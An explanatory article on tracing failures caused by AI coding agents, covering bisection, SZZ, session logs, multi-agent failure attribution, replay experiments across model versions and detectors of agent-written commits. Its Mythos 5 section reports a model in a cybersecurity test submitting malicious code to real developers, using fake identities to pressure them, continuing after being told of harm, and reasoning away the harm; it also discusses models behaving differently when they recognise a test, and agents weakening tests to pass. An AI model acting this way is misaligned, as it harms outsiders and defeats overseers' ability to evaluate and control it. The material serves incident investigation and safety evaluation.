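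An investigator who has a test for the failure can use bisection to find the commit that introduced it, even without suspecting a particular commit. The investigator gives Git one commit where the test passes and a later one where it fails. Git picks a commit halfway between them, the investigator runs the test there, and each result rules out half of the remaining history. Finding the first bad commit among N takes about log₂ N tests, so 1,000 commits need about 10.

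With the 8-second test, bisection returns `d482`. If the stand-in waited 40 seconds, bisection would return `c310`, because even the old timeout would run out and trigger a second refund. The real provider never takes 40 seconds, so that answer would be wrong for this incident. The test has to copy the conditions of the failure, which are in the provider's log.

The SZZ method starts from the repair. Its name comes from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who proposed it in 2005, according to *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021). It works like this:

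1. Find the commit that fixed the bug, often from a bug number in the commit message.
2. List the lines that the fix removed or replaced.
3. Use `blame` on the version just before the fix to find the commits that last changed those lines.
4. Discard impossible candidates, such as commits made after someone had reported the bug.

The remaining commits are suspects. SZZ can be automated and doesn't need a test, so it suits studies of thousands of bugs. A variant traces published security vulnerabilities.

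The commit that SZZ returns as a bug's origin depends on how the team fixed the bug. For the duplicate refunds, SZZ returns nothing because the fix, `f7b9`, only added a line. If the shop had instead restored the 30-second timeout, SZZ would have returned `d482`. If the shop had deleted the retry code, SZZ would have returned `c310`, or `e05f` in a version of SZZ that doesn't allow for reformatting.

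| Method | Answer for the duplicate refunds |
| --- | --- |
| `git blame` on the retry code | `e05f`; `c310` if Git skips the reformatting |
| Bisection, provider replies after 8 seconds | `d482` |
| Bisection, provider replies after 40 seconds | `c310` |
| SZZ from the actual fix | No answer |
| SZZ from a fix that restores the timeout | `d482` |

### Where the methods mislead

Reformatting is the easiest problem to deal with. According to *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026), an early improvement to SZZ ignored changes to comments and blank lines, and later versions also exclude refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does.

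Moved code is harder to trace. If someone moves a function to a new file, `blame` normally returns the commit that moved it. Git has options that look for where the lines came from, but they skip short passages, which would match too many places. Agents can reorganise a large file in minutes, so a project they work on may have many such moves.

A tangled commit mixes changes with different purposes. If the September agent had also updated a library and renamed some settings in `d482`, bisection would still return the right commit, but the investigator would have to split it and test the parts. When a bug fix is tangled, some of the lines it removed have nothing to do with the bug, so SZZ also flags commits that didn't introduce the bug. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, points out that filtering out tangled or refactoring commits can discard the commit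 that did.

Faults of omission leave no faulty line to trace. The same study notes that SZZ fails when the fix removes no lines. Bisection also fails if the protection never existed, because there is no good commit to start from. Moonwell's missing price check was a fault of this kind. The investigator has to look for where someone should have added the check, such as the request that first described the feature, and judge what a reasonable developer would have included.

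When two changes work separately but fail together, bisection returns whichever came second. If the changes were on separate branches, it returns the merge that joined the branches, and the person who merged them may not have written any code. The remedy is to test every combination of the changes. In the refund case, that means testing with neither change, with the retry code alone, with the short timeout alone, and with both, which is the only combination that pays anyone twice.

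Intermittent faults can also mislead a bisection. If a fault appears in one run out of five, a bad commit passes a single test 80% of the time, so one pass is weak evidence that the commit is good. A bad commit would pass 20 times in a row only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰), so the investigator would need roughly 20 runs at each commit.

### From the change to the session

If the commit has a session identifier in its trailer, finding the session takes seconds. Commit `d482` leads to session `5be7a4`, whose log still exists. The log shows that the agent searched for the code behind the refund page, found the timeout setting and changed it, but never opened the file with the retry code. The agent also ran the page's tests, which passed, but none of them used a slow provider.

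Without an identifier, the investigator can search the session logs for the command that made the commit. Leith did this for a whole project, a 21,000-line Python program that works out the format of messages used by Apple's software. Claude wrote all of the program's code and tests over several weeks. The history has 210 commits, 14 of which combined several different changes, and the transcripts cover 25 sessions and 678 instructions from the user. Once Leith had found the command behind a commit, the surrounding instructions and actions usually showed what had prompted the commit.

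Leith also built a tool that traces smaller pieces of code. It splits each function into blocks wherever the code branches, then uses Git to find every commit that changed those lines. Git often couldn't trace a block's earlier history when Claude had moved part of a large file into a new one. In those cases the tool searches for the same text in the older file or, if the text is too common, for a function of the same name. It accepts a match only if a single commit changed both files, and otherwise reports the block as unresolved. Leith says that searching by function name cut the share of unresolved blocks from 11.4% to 0.4%, but gives the remaining share as 1.9% elsewhere in the same paper. Either figure would be low enough for most investigations, though other projects may move code in ways this tool can't trace.

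A second tool finds errors that never reached a commit. It searches the transcripts for a failed test run, followed by an edit and a passing run of the same tests. Agents also produce this pattern when they break code on purpose to check that a test fails, so a model read each case and a person checked the ones it classified as errors. Of 105 occasions when Claude generated code and the transcript survived, 15 (14.3%) involved a real error that Claude fixed before committing. Eight were in the tests and four in the program. In the other three, Claude had changed the code correctly but hadn't updated the tests.

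None of the 15 left a trace in the commits. An investigator who reads only the commit history can't tell whether the agent got the code right at once or struggled with it. That can matter if, for example, the agent made a failing test pass by weakening the test. The commit might look like a tidy improvement, while the session log would show the earlier failure.

### Recovering the configuration and the human decisions

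For the September session, the investigator looks up the configuration record of the request that changed the timeout, not just the one saved at the start of the session.

The June session is harder to investigate. The shop still has the session's identifiers, including the model ID and the hashes, but it no longer has the request itself, so the investigator can't tell whether anyone told the agent how long the provider could take.

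The investigator should then list the human decisions, with what each person could see at the time:

- In June someone asked for the retry code. The best remaining evidence is the pull request's description, "Retry refunds when the provider doesn't answer".
- Koster approved `c310` after its tests had passed. In those tests the provider answered at once or not at all.
- In September a support manager asked for the refund page to stop freezing. The session log has the exact words.
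- Koster approved `d482`, a change to one line of a settings file. The review page showed that line but not the retry code.
- The team chose to keep the logs of file-editing sessions for only 90 days.

The list shows that nothing on the second review screen pointed to the first change, made three months earlier. Koster is still easy to blame, because Koster's name appears twice. A note beside the timeout setting, saying that the retry code needs a timeout longer than 20 seconds, would probably have helped more than a more careful reviewer.

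### How far to trust the agent's explanation

An agent can read the code and logs much faster than a person, so most teams will ask one what went wrong. Leith measured how often such explanations were right. Models split Claude's answers to the user into separate statements and checked about 3,900 of them against the code, its later history and the transcripts. A root-cause diagnosis counted as confirmed if, for example, a fix aimed at that cause removed the symptom.

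By this measure, 89.3% of root-cause diagnoses were accurate (275 of 308). A second model, from a different company, gave a figure of 90.5%. Claude scored 94.3% on simple facts about the code and 91.1% on explanations of how existing code worked. Its proposed fixes scored 79.4%, or about 93% after excluding proposals that counted as failures only because the user chose not to adopt them.

A person checked a sample of the root-cause verdicts and agreed with 96.6% of them, so the scoring looks sound. But the study covers only one project and one family of models, and it left out statements that the scorers could not reproduce.

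Small error rates add up over a long answer. Even without the proposed fixes, between 21.6% and 23.0% of Claude's answers contained at least one inaccurate statement. A wrong diagnosis can also sound plausible. In one example, the user couldn't find a file Claude had mentioned, and Claude explained that the file was in Claude's separate workspace. Soon afterwards, Claude ran the same command in that workspace and got the same error. The file had never existed, because a tool failure had silently blocked every attempt to create it.

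Leith's figures are for diagnoses made during the work, mostly of faults in a program that Claude could run and test. They don't measure how well an agent explains its own conduct months later. An agent in a new session has only the log, if somebody provides it, just like any other reader. If it says "I assumed the retries were safe", it is guessing at what happened in a session it can't remember.

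An agent's account is therefore a good lead. It can tell an investigator where to look first, and it will usually be right, but a finding shouldn't rest on it alone. The useful parts are those that other evidence can confirm. If the agent says the timeout change caused the duplicates, the four-way test shows whether it did. If the agent says it didn't know about the retry code, the log shows whether it opened the file. Any claim about its reasons that the log can't support should be left out of the findings or reported only as the agent's explanation.

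### Failures with several agents

The shop's two agents worked three months apart. In many systems, several agents share one task and pass each other instructions and results, and the log of a single run has to show which agent went wrong.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the first benchmark for this, called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems that were trying to answer questions about the real world. For each run, three experts identified the decisive error. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An agent's mistake at a certain step is decisive if

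Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that step corrected) = 0,

where the earlier steps stay the same and the later ones adjust to the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. The experts worked this out by reading, which took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then gave the logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o. The best method for finding the responsible agent was to show the model the whole log at once, which was right 53.5% of the time on average. The best method for finding the responsible step was to go through the log one step at a time, which was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, accuracy in finding the step fell almost to zero.

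Later methods do much better, mostly by helping the model decide what to read:

- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a filter called DuoTrace on successful runs. It picks out the fifth of the steps that look least normal and passes them to a model with the steps around them.
- Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, work backwards from the final result, following the points where one agent handed work to another.
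- Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how an error spreads and look separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
- Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, check whether each agent used the information it received correctly. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. The agents that repeated it afterwards had only passed it on.

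*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for Claude Opus 5 with no special method. Its percentages suggest a test set of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, which is smaller than the full benchmark. The full benchmark has 126 short logs of at most 10 steps each and 58 long ones of up to 130 steps.

| Method, with percentage correct | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
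| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best 2025 figures with GPT-4o (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) | 54.3 | 25.5 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| DuoTrace (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | 72.2 | 58.7 | 72.4 | 31.0 |
| CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Luo and colleagues) | 71.4 | 52.4 | 65.5 | 32.8 |
| Error propagation (Liao and colleagues) | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| BLADE (Guo and colleagues) | 66.7 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 31.0 |
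| Claude Opus 5, simple prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

DuoTrace has the highest step accuracy of these over the whole benchmark, at 50.0%. Its agent accuracy is 72.3%. I would put little weight on the order of the others, because the conditions differed. For instance, Luo and colleagues gave their model the correct answers to the tasks, while Guo and colleagues did not.

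Accuracy also depends heavily on how the log is presented. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in only 3.4% of the long logs when it received each one whole with a plain prompt.

Real incidents may be harder to trace than the benchmark. Luo and colleagues also tested CoLFA on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps. At best, it found the exact step in 23.6% of runs and came within five steps in 36.2%. Scores for naming the agent can also overstate how well a method traces failures, because it may name the right agent but blame the wrong step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the long logs but the right step in only 6.9%.

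Better logs help about as much as better methods. The Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026) judged that at least 21% of the failures can't be reliably attributed without those inputs. On their own set of 220 failures, adding the inputs and the details of the system raised step accuracy from 17% to 30%, and letting the method rerun parts of the task raised it to 33%. A team that saves only its agents' replies would lose much of that accuracy.

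Some of the answers still counted as errors may be reasonable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts label 289 runs independently, and they disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to solve the problem with code. The paper argues that a benchmark with one correct answer marks reasonable answers as wrong. An investigator would therefore do better to ask for several candidate steps with reasons. Each step is still only a candidate. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) calls for replays because reading a log can't separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside it.

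For the duplicate refunds, the answer depends on the definition. Correcting either the retry code or the timeout change would have prevented them, so the Who&When rule selects the retry code because it came first, even though it was sound when the agent wrote it. Chen and colleagues instead assign a failure to a later step if someone at that step had the job of catching the problem and missed it. Applied to people as well as agents, their rule would select Koster's approval of the timeout, provided that checking for such conflicts was part of Koster's job.

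*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a better term for this case, "diffuse causation", in which many individually reasonable actions together cause harm and no single step is decisive. The shop's findings should therefore name both `c310` and `d482`, with their sessions and configurations, and record that nobody saw the two changes together.

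## Testing whether the model version caused the failure

The records can show which session and configuration did the work, but another configuration might have failed just as often. H. Koster's agent was following an out-of-date wiki page when it deleted 40 real orders, and other models might have deleted the same orders after reading that page. The investigator can test this by running the task again with a different model.

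A fair comparison changes one part of the configuration and keeps everything else the same. In Koster's case, that means running each model with the same request, the same permissions, version 14 of the wiki page and a copy of the database from just before the deletion. If a second model gets the corrected wiki page, it will seem less likely to make the same mistake than it really is.

The investigator also has to choose another model for comparison, because a model can only be worse relative to another. The most useful choice is one the team could have used at the time, such as the previous version. A model released since then was not available, but comparing against it may help the shop decide whether to upgrade.

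### The order of the tests

1. Replay the original configuration many times. This gives its failure rate and shows whether the records are good enough to reproduce the failure.
2. Swap the model and leave the rest alone.
3. Restore the original model and change the prompt, for example to "delete November orders that have no payment".
4. Restore the prompt and change the harness.
5. Try the changes that mattered in combination, in case one of them matters only alongside another.

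If the investigator changes the model and the prompt together and the failure disappears, either change could be the reason. The investigator therefore restores each part before changing the next.

The original failure may not recur in step 1. If its true rate were 6%, 50 replays would all succeed only about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰), so 50 clean replays suggest that the failure is rarer than that or that the replay is missing something the failure depends on, such as the old wiki page.

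Swapping the model is an imperfect test because effort levels don't match across models. Swapping the harness for a different product is even cruder, because the system prompt, tools and context handling change too. Testing an earlier version of the same harness is a better comparison, and could have exposed the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning in spring 2026.

The starting point also affects what a replay tests. The new model may avoid the situation altogether if the replay starts from the beginning. Starting halfway tests only what it does in a situation another model got it into.

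Replays must not affect real customers or systems. The shop can give the agent a copy of the database, or play back the tool results from the session log. Playback works only until the agent makes a call that isn't in the log. After that, the investigator needs a working copy of the system or a simulator that generates plausible results. The team should also decide what counts as a failure before the first run, and whoever grades the results shouldn't know which version produced them.

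### Why identical replays differ

Most of the variation usually comes from sampling, because the serving software picks each token partly at random. Someone who controls that software can fix the random seed or make it always take the most probable token.

The output can still vary with how busy the provider's server is. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so the order affects the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds down both times, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A difference like this can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may differ.

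Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent a Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the low-level code to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In one of their tests, this change slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42. Two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes that work similarly.

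That solves the problem for a team that runs its own model on fixed hardware and software, but a customer of a commercial API depends on how the provider runs its servers. Deterministic inference also doesn't control for changes outside the model, such as an edited web page, a new search result or a different date in the system prompt.

Exact reproduction is a good check on the records. If a replay matches a long original output word for word, the investigator can be fairly confident that nothing important is missing from them. The investigator still needs repeated runs, because a deterministic model that fails on the original prompt might succeed with an added comma, so one failure by version A and one success by version B could be an accident of wording. To estimate failure rates, the investigator should vary the random seed or make small changes to the prompt's wording that don't affect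 its meaning.

### How many replays a comparison needs

Suppose version A fails in 12 of 200 replays of a task and version B in 4 of 200. Their failure rates are 6% and 2%, a difference of 4 percentage points. The standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would vary between experiments of this size, is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 200) ≈ 0.0195,

or 1.95 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 0.2 to 7.8 points. A is probably worse, but the difference could be negligible or almost twice the estimate.

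The interval barely excludes zero, and I wouldn't rely on that. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.07. If the two versions were equally likely to fail, a gap at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time.

The experiment was also too small. If the true rates are 6% and 2%, an experiment with 200 runs of each version has only about a 54% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. The standard formula for an 80% chance (80% power) is

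n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.04² ≈ 370 runs of each version.

Rare failures take far more runs to study. If the rates were 0.6% and 0.2%, the same formula would give about 3,900 runs each. An investigator who makes ten comparisons between configurations that don't really differ has up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so it's better to choose the likely causes from the session log than to test every setting.

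### What the rates mean for one incident

If both versions ran the same 1,000 tasks at the estimated failure rates, A would fail 60 and B would fail 20. B would fail at most 20 of the 60 tasks that A failed, so it would avoid at least 40 of A's failures, or two-thirds. On these figures, B would more likely than not have avoided this incident.

The two-thirds estimate is imprecise, however. A's estimated rate is three times B's, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 1 to 9, so the minimum share of failures that B would have avoided could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 90%.

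More replays would narrow the range, but they wouldn't show whether B would have succeeded in the original run, because each replay is a new attempt and B sometimes fails too. The rates also apply only to this task. A may be the better model for most of the team's other work, in which case choosing it was reasonable even if it made this failure more likely.

### When the provider has retired the model

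An investigator can't measure A's failure rate if nobody can run A. Another cloud may still offer the model, which is worth checking first. The provider may also have kept the weights. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that commitment doesn't include letting customers run them. An investigator would have to ask, and the company's servers and safety filters may have changed since the incident. Anyone who saved a copy of an open-weight model doesn't need the provider to run it.

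Testing the successor only measures the successor's failure rate, but that can still help. If every current model often fails the task, the instructions or the data are probably at fault, and the old model may have been no worse than the rest. If they all succeed, the old model is more likely to be the cause, though its failure may have been a rare accident. Either way, the team should report that nobody has tested the original version. Providers usually announce shutdown dates, so a team with an open investigation should run its replays before then.

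### The Mythos 5 investigation

Two organisations replayed in detail an incident that happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, AISI gave several models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its testers gave the models access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do.

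In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods and failed, then attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that the target installs). It submitted malicious code to a GitHub project belonging to real developers with no connection to the exercise, and used fake identities to press them to accept it, but they refused. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs.

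XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports 10 such runs among the 122 by all models, which leaves one among the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was therefore 21% for Claude Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs used two kinds of simulated network, and some had faulty instructions, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

UK AISI introduced its replays on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The replays began at the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. On long tasks, the harness periodically replaces the conversation with a summary, so the researchers could edit the summary and let a model continue from there. Another AI system made up the results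 of the model's tool calls, without internet access.

The researchers first removed misleading words, such as "persona" for the real developers. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. In separate tests, they asked the models directly whether the attack would harm a real person.

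After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack, even after all 16 clarifications.

Anthropic replayed the same run itself, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the figures. The table shows them beside AISI's.

| Starting point | What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did |
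| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attack | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of replays (Anthropic) |
| Before the attack | Added a note to its earlier reasoning that its actions might harm real people | Began the attack in 13% (Anthropic) |
| Middle or late in the attack | Nothing | Stopped in 2% (Anthropic) |
| Middle or late in the attack | Showed that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% (Anthropic) |
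| About to submit the code | Added all 16 clarifications | Continued in 25 of 25 (AISI) |
| About to submit the code | Added the clarifications and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Continued in 3 of 25 (AISI) |

Anthropic explains this as a kind of "momentum". Information about harm had a large effect before the attack and very little once it had started, and AISI's result of 25 out of 25 fits that pattern. But the two early results don't isolate the effect of timing, because Anthropic edited the model's own reasoning while AISI edited a summary of facts.

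AISI was reasonably alarmed that Mythos 5 ignored an explicit ban in 3 of 25 runs, but the 22 runs in which it complied matter more for the question of cause. The ban reduced continued attacks from 100% to 12%, and with 25 runs in each group, that drop is far too large to be chance. The ban usually stopped the attack, which 16 facts had failed to do. I can't fully reconcile this with the 5% from Anthropic's replays, because the edited transcripts in those replays also indicated that the approach was wrong, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). The difference may depend on the form of the correction or how far the attack had gone.

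Järviniemi and colleagues also examined Mythos 5's justifications. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often said no because the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, although many human developers use Claude. The researchers listed 15 such invalid arguments, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they lacked the training data to test that.

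### How other models behaved

Both organisations then swapped the model. Bot Mutiny reports that newer models, including Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and one internal research model, started the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. These newer models were continuing from Mythos 5's work, not their own. In AISI's replays, Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but the other models in its main comparison often did, including some that said the attack would harm a real person.

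AISI also tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios of the same type, to see whether the problem went beyond one transcript. Järviniemi and colleagues report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going further |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
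| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Judging by the last column, which comes from the models' own reasoning, GPT-5.5 might attack more often if attacking were easier, so its zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, since 153 of its 200 runs hit a length limit. The 500 runs cover 100 scenarios, five times each, so they are less informative than 500 different scenarios would be.

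A newer version isn't always safer. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more of this behaviour in GPT-6 Astra than in the two earlier OpenAI models. An investigator who only compared Mythos 5 with its successors could easily get the impression that newer versions are always safer.

The model version clearly made a large difference in these tests. Whether it would make the same difference outside them is harder to say.

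### When a model recognises a test

A replay can overstate the danger if the model thinks the other people are simulated, because it may then do things it wouldn't do to real ones. If the model suspects that someone is testing its conduct, it may behave unusually well, and the replay will make it look safer than it is.

In 89% of AISI's invented scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result is difficult to interpret. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits). The Claude models that succeeded it did so much more often and attacked much less. XenoSpectrum notes that Anthropic suggests better alignment training as a possible reason for the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models attacked less because they had recognised the test.

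Nobody has separated the two explanations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic linked the model's internal awareness of a test to something the model did in 43% of the transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the behaviour, or even in which direction.

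A model can say it is in a simulation while causing real damage, so that remark alone is not a good reason to discard a run. Mythos 5 said this about real people in the original incident. Anthropic described four other incidents in which its models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them.

An ordinary company can make its replays harder to recognise as tests by starting from the recorded session and using a realistic copy of its data. The shop's agent is more likely to suspect a test if the database contains only three customers, all called Test. The investigator should also count how often each version mentions being tested. If B does so in half its runs and A almost never does, B's low failure rate is less reliable. The count will miss any model that recognises a test without writing it down.

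### Joint causes

Mythos 5 was only one cause of the July incident. Some of AISI's instructions mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. Internet access made an attack on outsiders possible, and the filters that might have stopped it were off. Bot Mutiny reports that AISI accepted that its design choices and settings had "enabled the behaviour" to some degree. A replay with corrected instructions would help measure how much the mistaken ones contributed.

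A cause is necessary if the failure wouldn't have happened without it, and one failure can have several necessary causes. Often a model error, an unclear instruction and a missed review are all necessary. In AISI's case, however, the maintainers refused the code at review, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Take versions A and B again, and suppose the investigator also tests a clearer instruction:

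| Failures in 200 replays | Original instruction | Clearer instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version A | 12 | 3 |
| Version B | 4 | 3 |

Switching to B lowers the failure rate by 4 percentage points with the original instruction but doesn't change it with the clearer one. Because of this interaction, "the model caused it" and "the instruction caused it" are both defensible. The evidence for the interaction is weak, since the 95% interval for the 4-point difference between the two effects runs from about −0.5 to 8.5 points. For 80% power, the investigator would need about 520 runs for each of the four combinations of model version and instruction.

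Now add a reviewer who misses half of the agent's errors, whichever version made them:

| Change | Agent fails | Reviewer misses the error | Failure gets through | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6% | 50% | 3% | |
| Version B | 2% | 50% | 1% | 67% |
| Clearer instruction | 1.5% | 50% | 0.75% | 75% |
| Reviewer misses only one error in ten | 6% | 10% | 0.6% | 80% |

The reductions add up to 222%, so they aren't shares of the blame. Each figure describes what would have happened if only one thing had been different. Reporting the failure as "67% the model's fault" would therefore be a mistake.

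The figures are more useful for deciding what to change. In Koster's case, replays could show whether another model would have checked for payments before deleting anything. The shop can correct the wiki page without waiting for the replays. The correction takes a few minutes and helps whichever model reads the page next.

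## Attributing code when no record was kept

Replaying a task with the original model requires knowing which model that was. For much of the code now in use, the commit has no AI co-author trailer and the session log is gone. A missing trailer doesn't prove that a human wrote the code. One Python project, requests, tells contributors in its policy to remove AI co-author trailers, according to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026).

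An investigator can still look for signs of an agent in the code and its description, or search for records that someone kept for another purpose.

### Three different questions

| Question | Example of an answer | What researchers have tested it on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did an agent or a person write this? | An agent | Real commits, real pull requests and short programs |
| Which agent wrote it? | Cursor | Real pull requests from five agents |
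| Which model version wrote it? | Claude Opus 4.6 | Programs that models wrote for the experiments |

Knowing which agent wrote the code doesn't identify the model version, since one agent can run several models. The studies described below didn't try to identify the agent behind a single commit, or the model version behind code from a real project, where people and agents edit the same files. Tracing an incident to a model version depends on the third question, which model version wrote the code, and that question has been studied under the least realistic conditions.

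### Telling agents from people

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic test of the first question in *Agent or Human?*. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub projects. They identified commits by Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules from the agents' special accounts, and commits by Claude Code from its co-author trailer. They then masked these signatures, tool links, templates and tool names, and trained detectors to separate the agents' commits from human ones. They tested the detectors on projects excluded from training.

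The best detector, which weighs the words in the commit message and the changed code, reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.859. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would reach 1.

The detector also needs a cut-off score, above which it flags a commit as written by an agent. Agents had written 5.9% of the 2.7 million commits in the test set. At the cut-off that Horikawa and colleagues had chosen using separate data, 33.2% of the commits that the best detector flagged were written by agents (its precision), and it flagged 49.7% of all agent commits (its recall).

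For 10,000 commits, those figures work out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent wrote it | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| Person wrote it | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |
| Total | 883 | 9,117 | 10,000 |

The detector correctly classifies 94% of the human commits. But because there are 16 human commits for every agent commit, the remaining 6% amounts to 590 human commits wrongly attributed to agents, twice the number of agent commits it correctly identifies.

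The general formula is

precision = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × f),

where s is the agents' share of commits, r is recall and f is the share of human commits that the detector wrongly flags. If agents had written half the commits, the same r and f would give a precision of about 89%. A detector can therefore look reliable in a balanced test and still be wrong about most of the people it accuses in practice.

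A stricter cut-off doesn't solve the problem. Horikawa and colleagues also built a detector that uses 32 measurements, such as message length and the number of changes per file. Its AUC was 0.792, but even among the 1% of commits it scored as most likely to be from agents, only 31.6% were.

Some of the commits counted as wrongly attributed to agents may have been attributed correctly, because "human" in this dataset means only that a commit had no recognised signature. Nobody knows how many unsigned agent commits the dataset contains.

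The detectors mostly react to wordiness. In a typical project, the median Claude Code commit message had 73 words and the median human one had 10. When the word-based detector used only the changed code, its AUC fell to 0.716. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same project, language and month, its AUC fell to 0.600 for Claude Code, even with the messages included. The detectors are therefore more likely to flag a person who writes long explanations, and they may miss an agent instructed to be brief.

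### New agents and later months

New agents appear often, so Horikawa and colleagues tested how well detectors recognize an agent that was not in their training data. For each agent tested, they also excluded every project in which it appeared. The word-based detector had an AUC of only 0.524 for Claude Code, which is close to chance, and 0.630 for Copilot. The detector based on measurements had higher AUCs, 0.702 for Claude Code and 0.706 for Copilot, but at its cut-off it identified only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits.

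The same detector scored much higher on Cursor, Devin and Google Jules, at 0.893 or more. These scores come from few commits (75 for Devin), and they may be partly due to the detector's training on Claude Code's messages, which are similarly long.

Detectors also become less reliable as agents' output changes. A detector trained on commits from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026, without retraining. The share of Copilot's commit messages containing the line "Initial plan" fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April before recovering. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that such changes to Copilot's templates may explain the dip in AUC.

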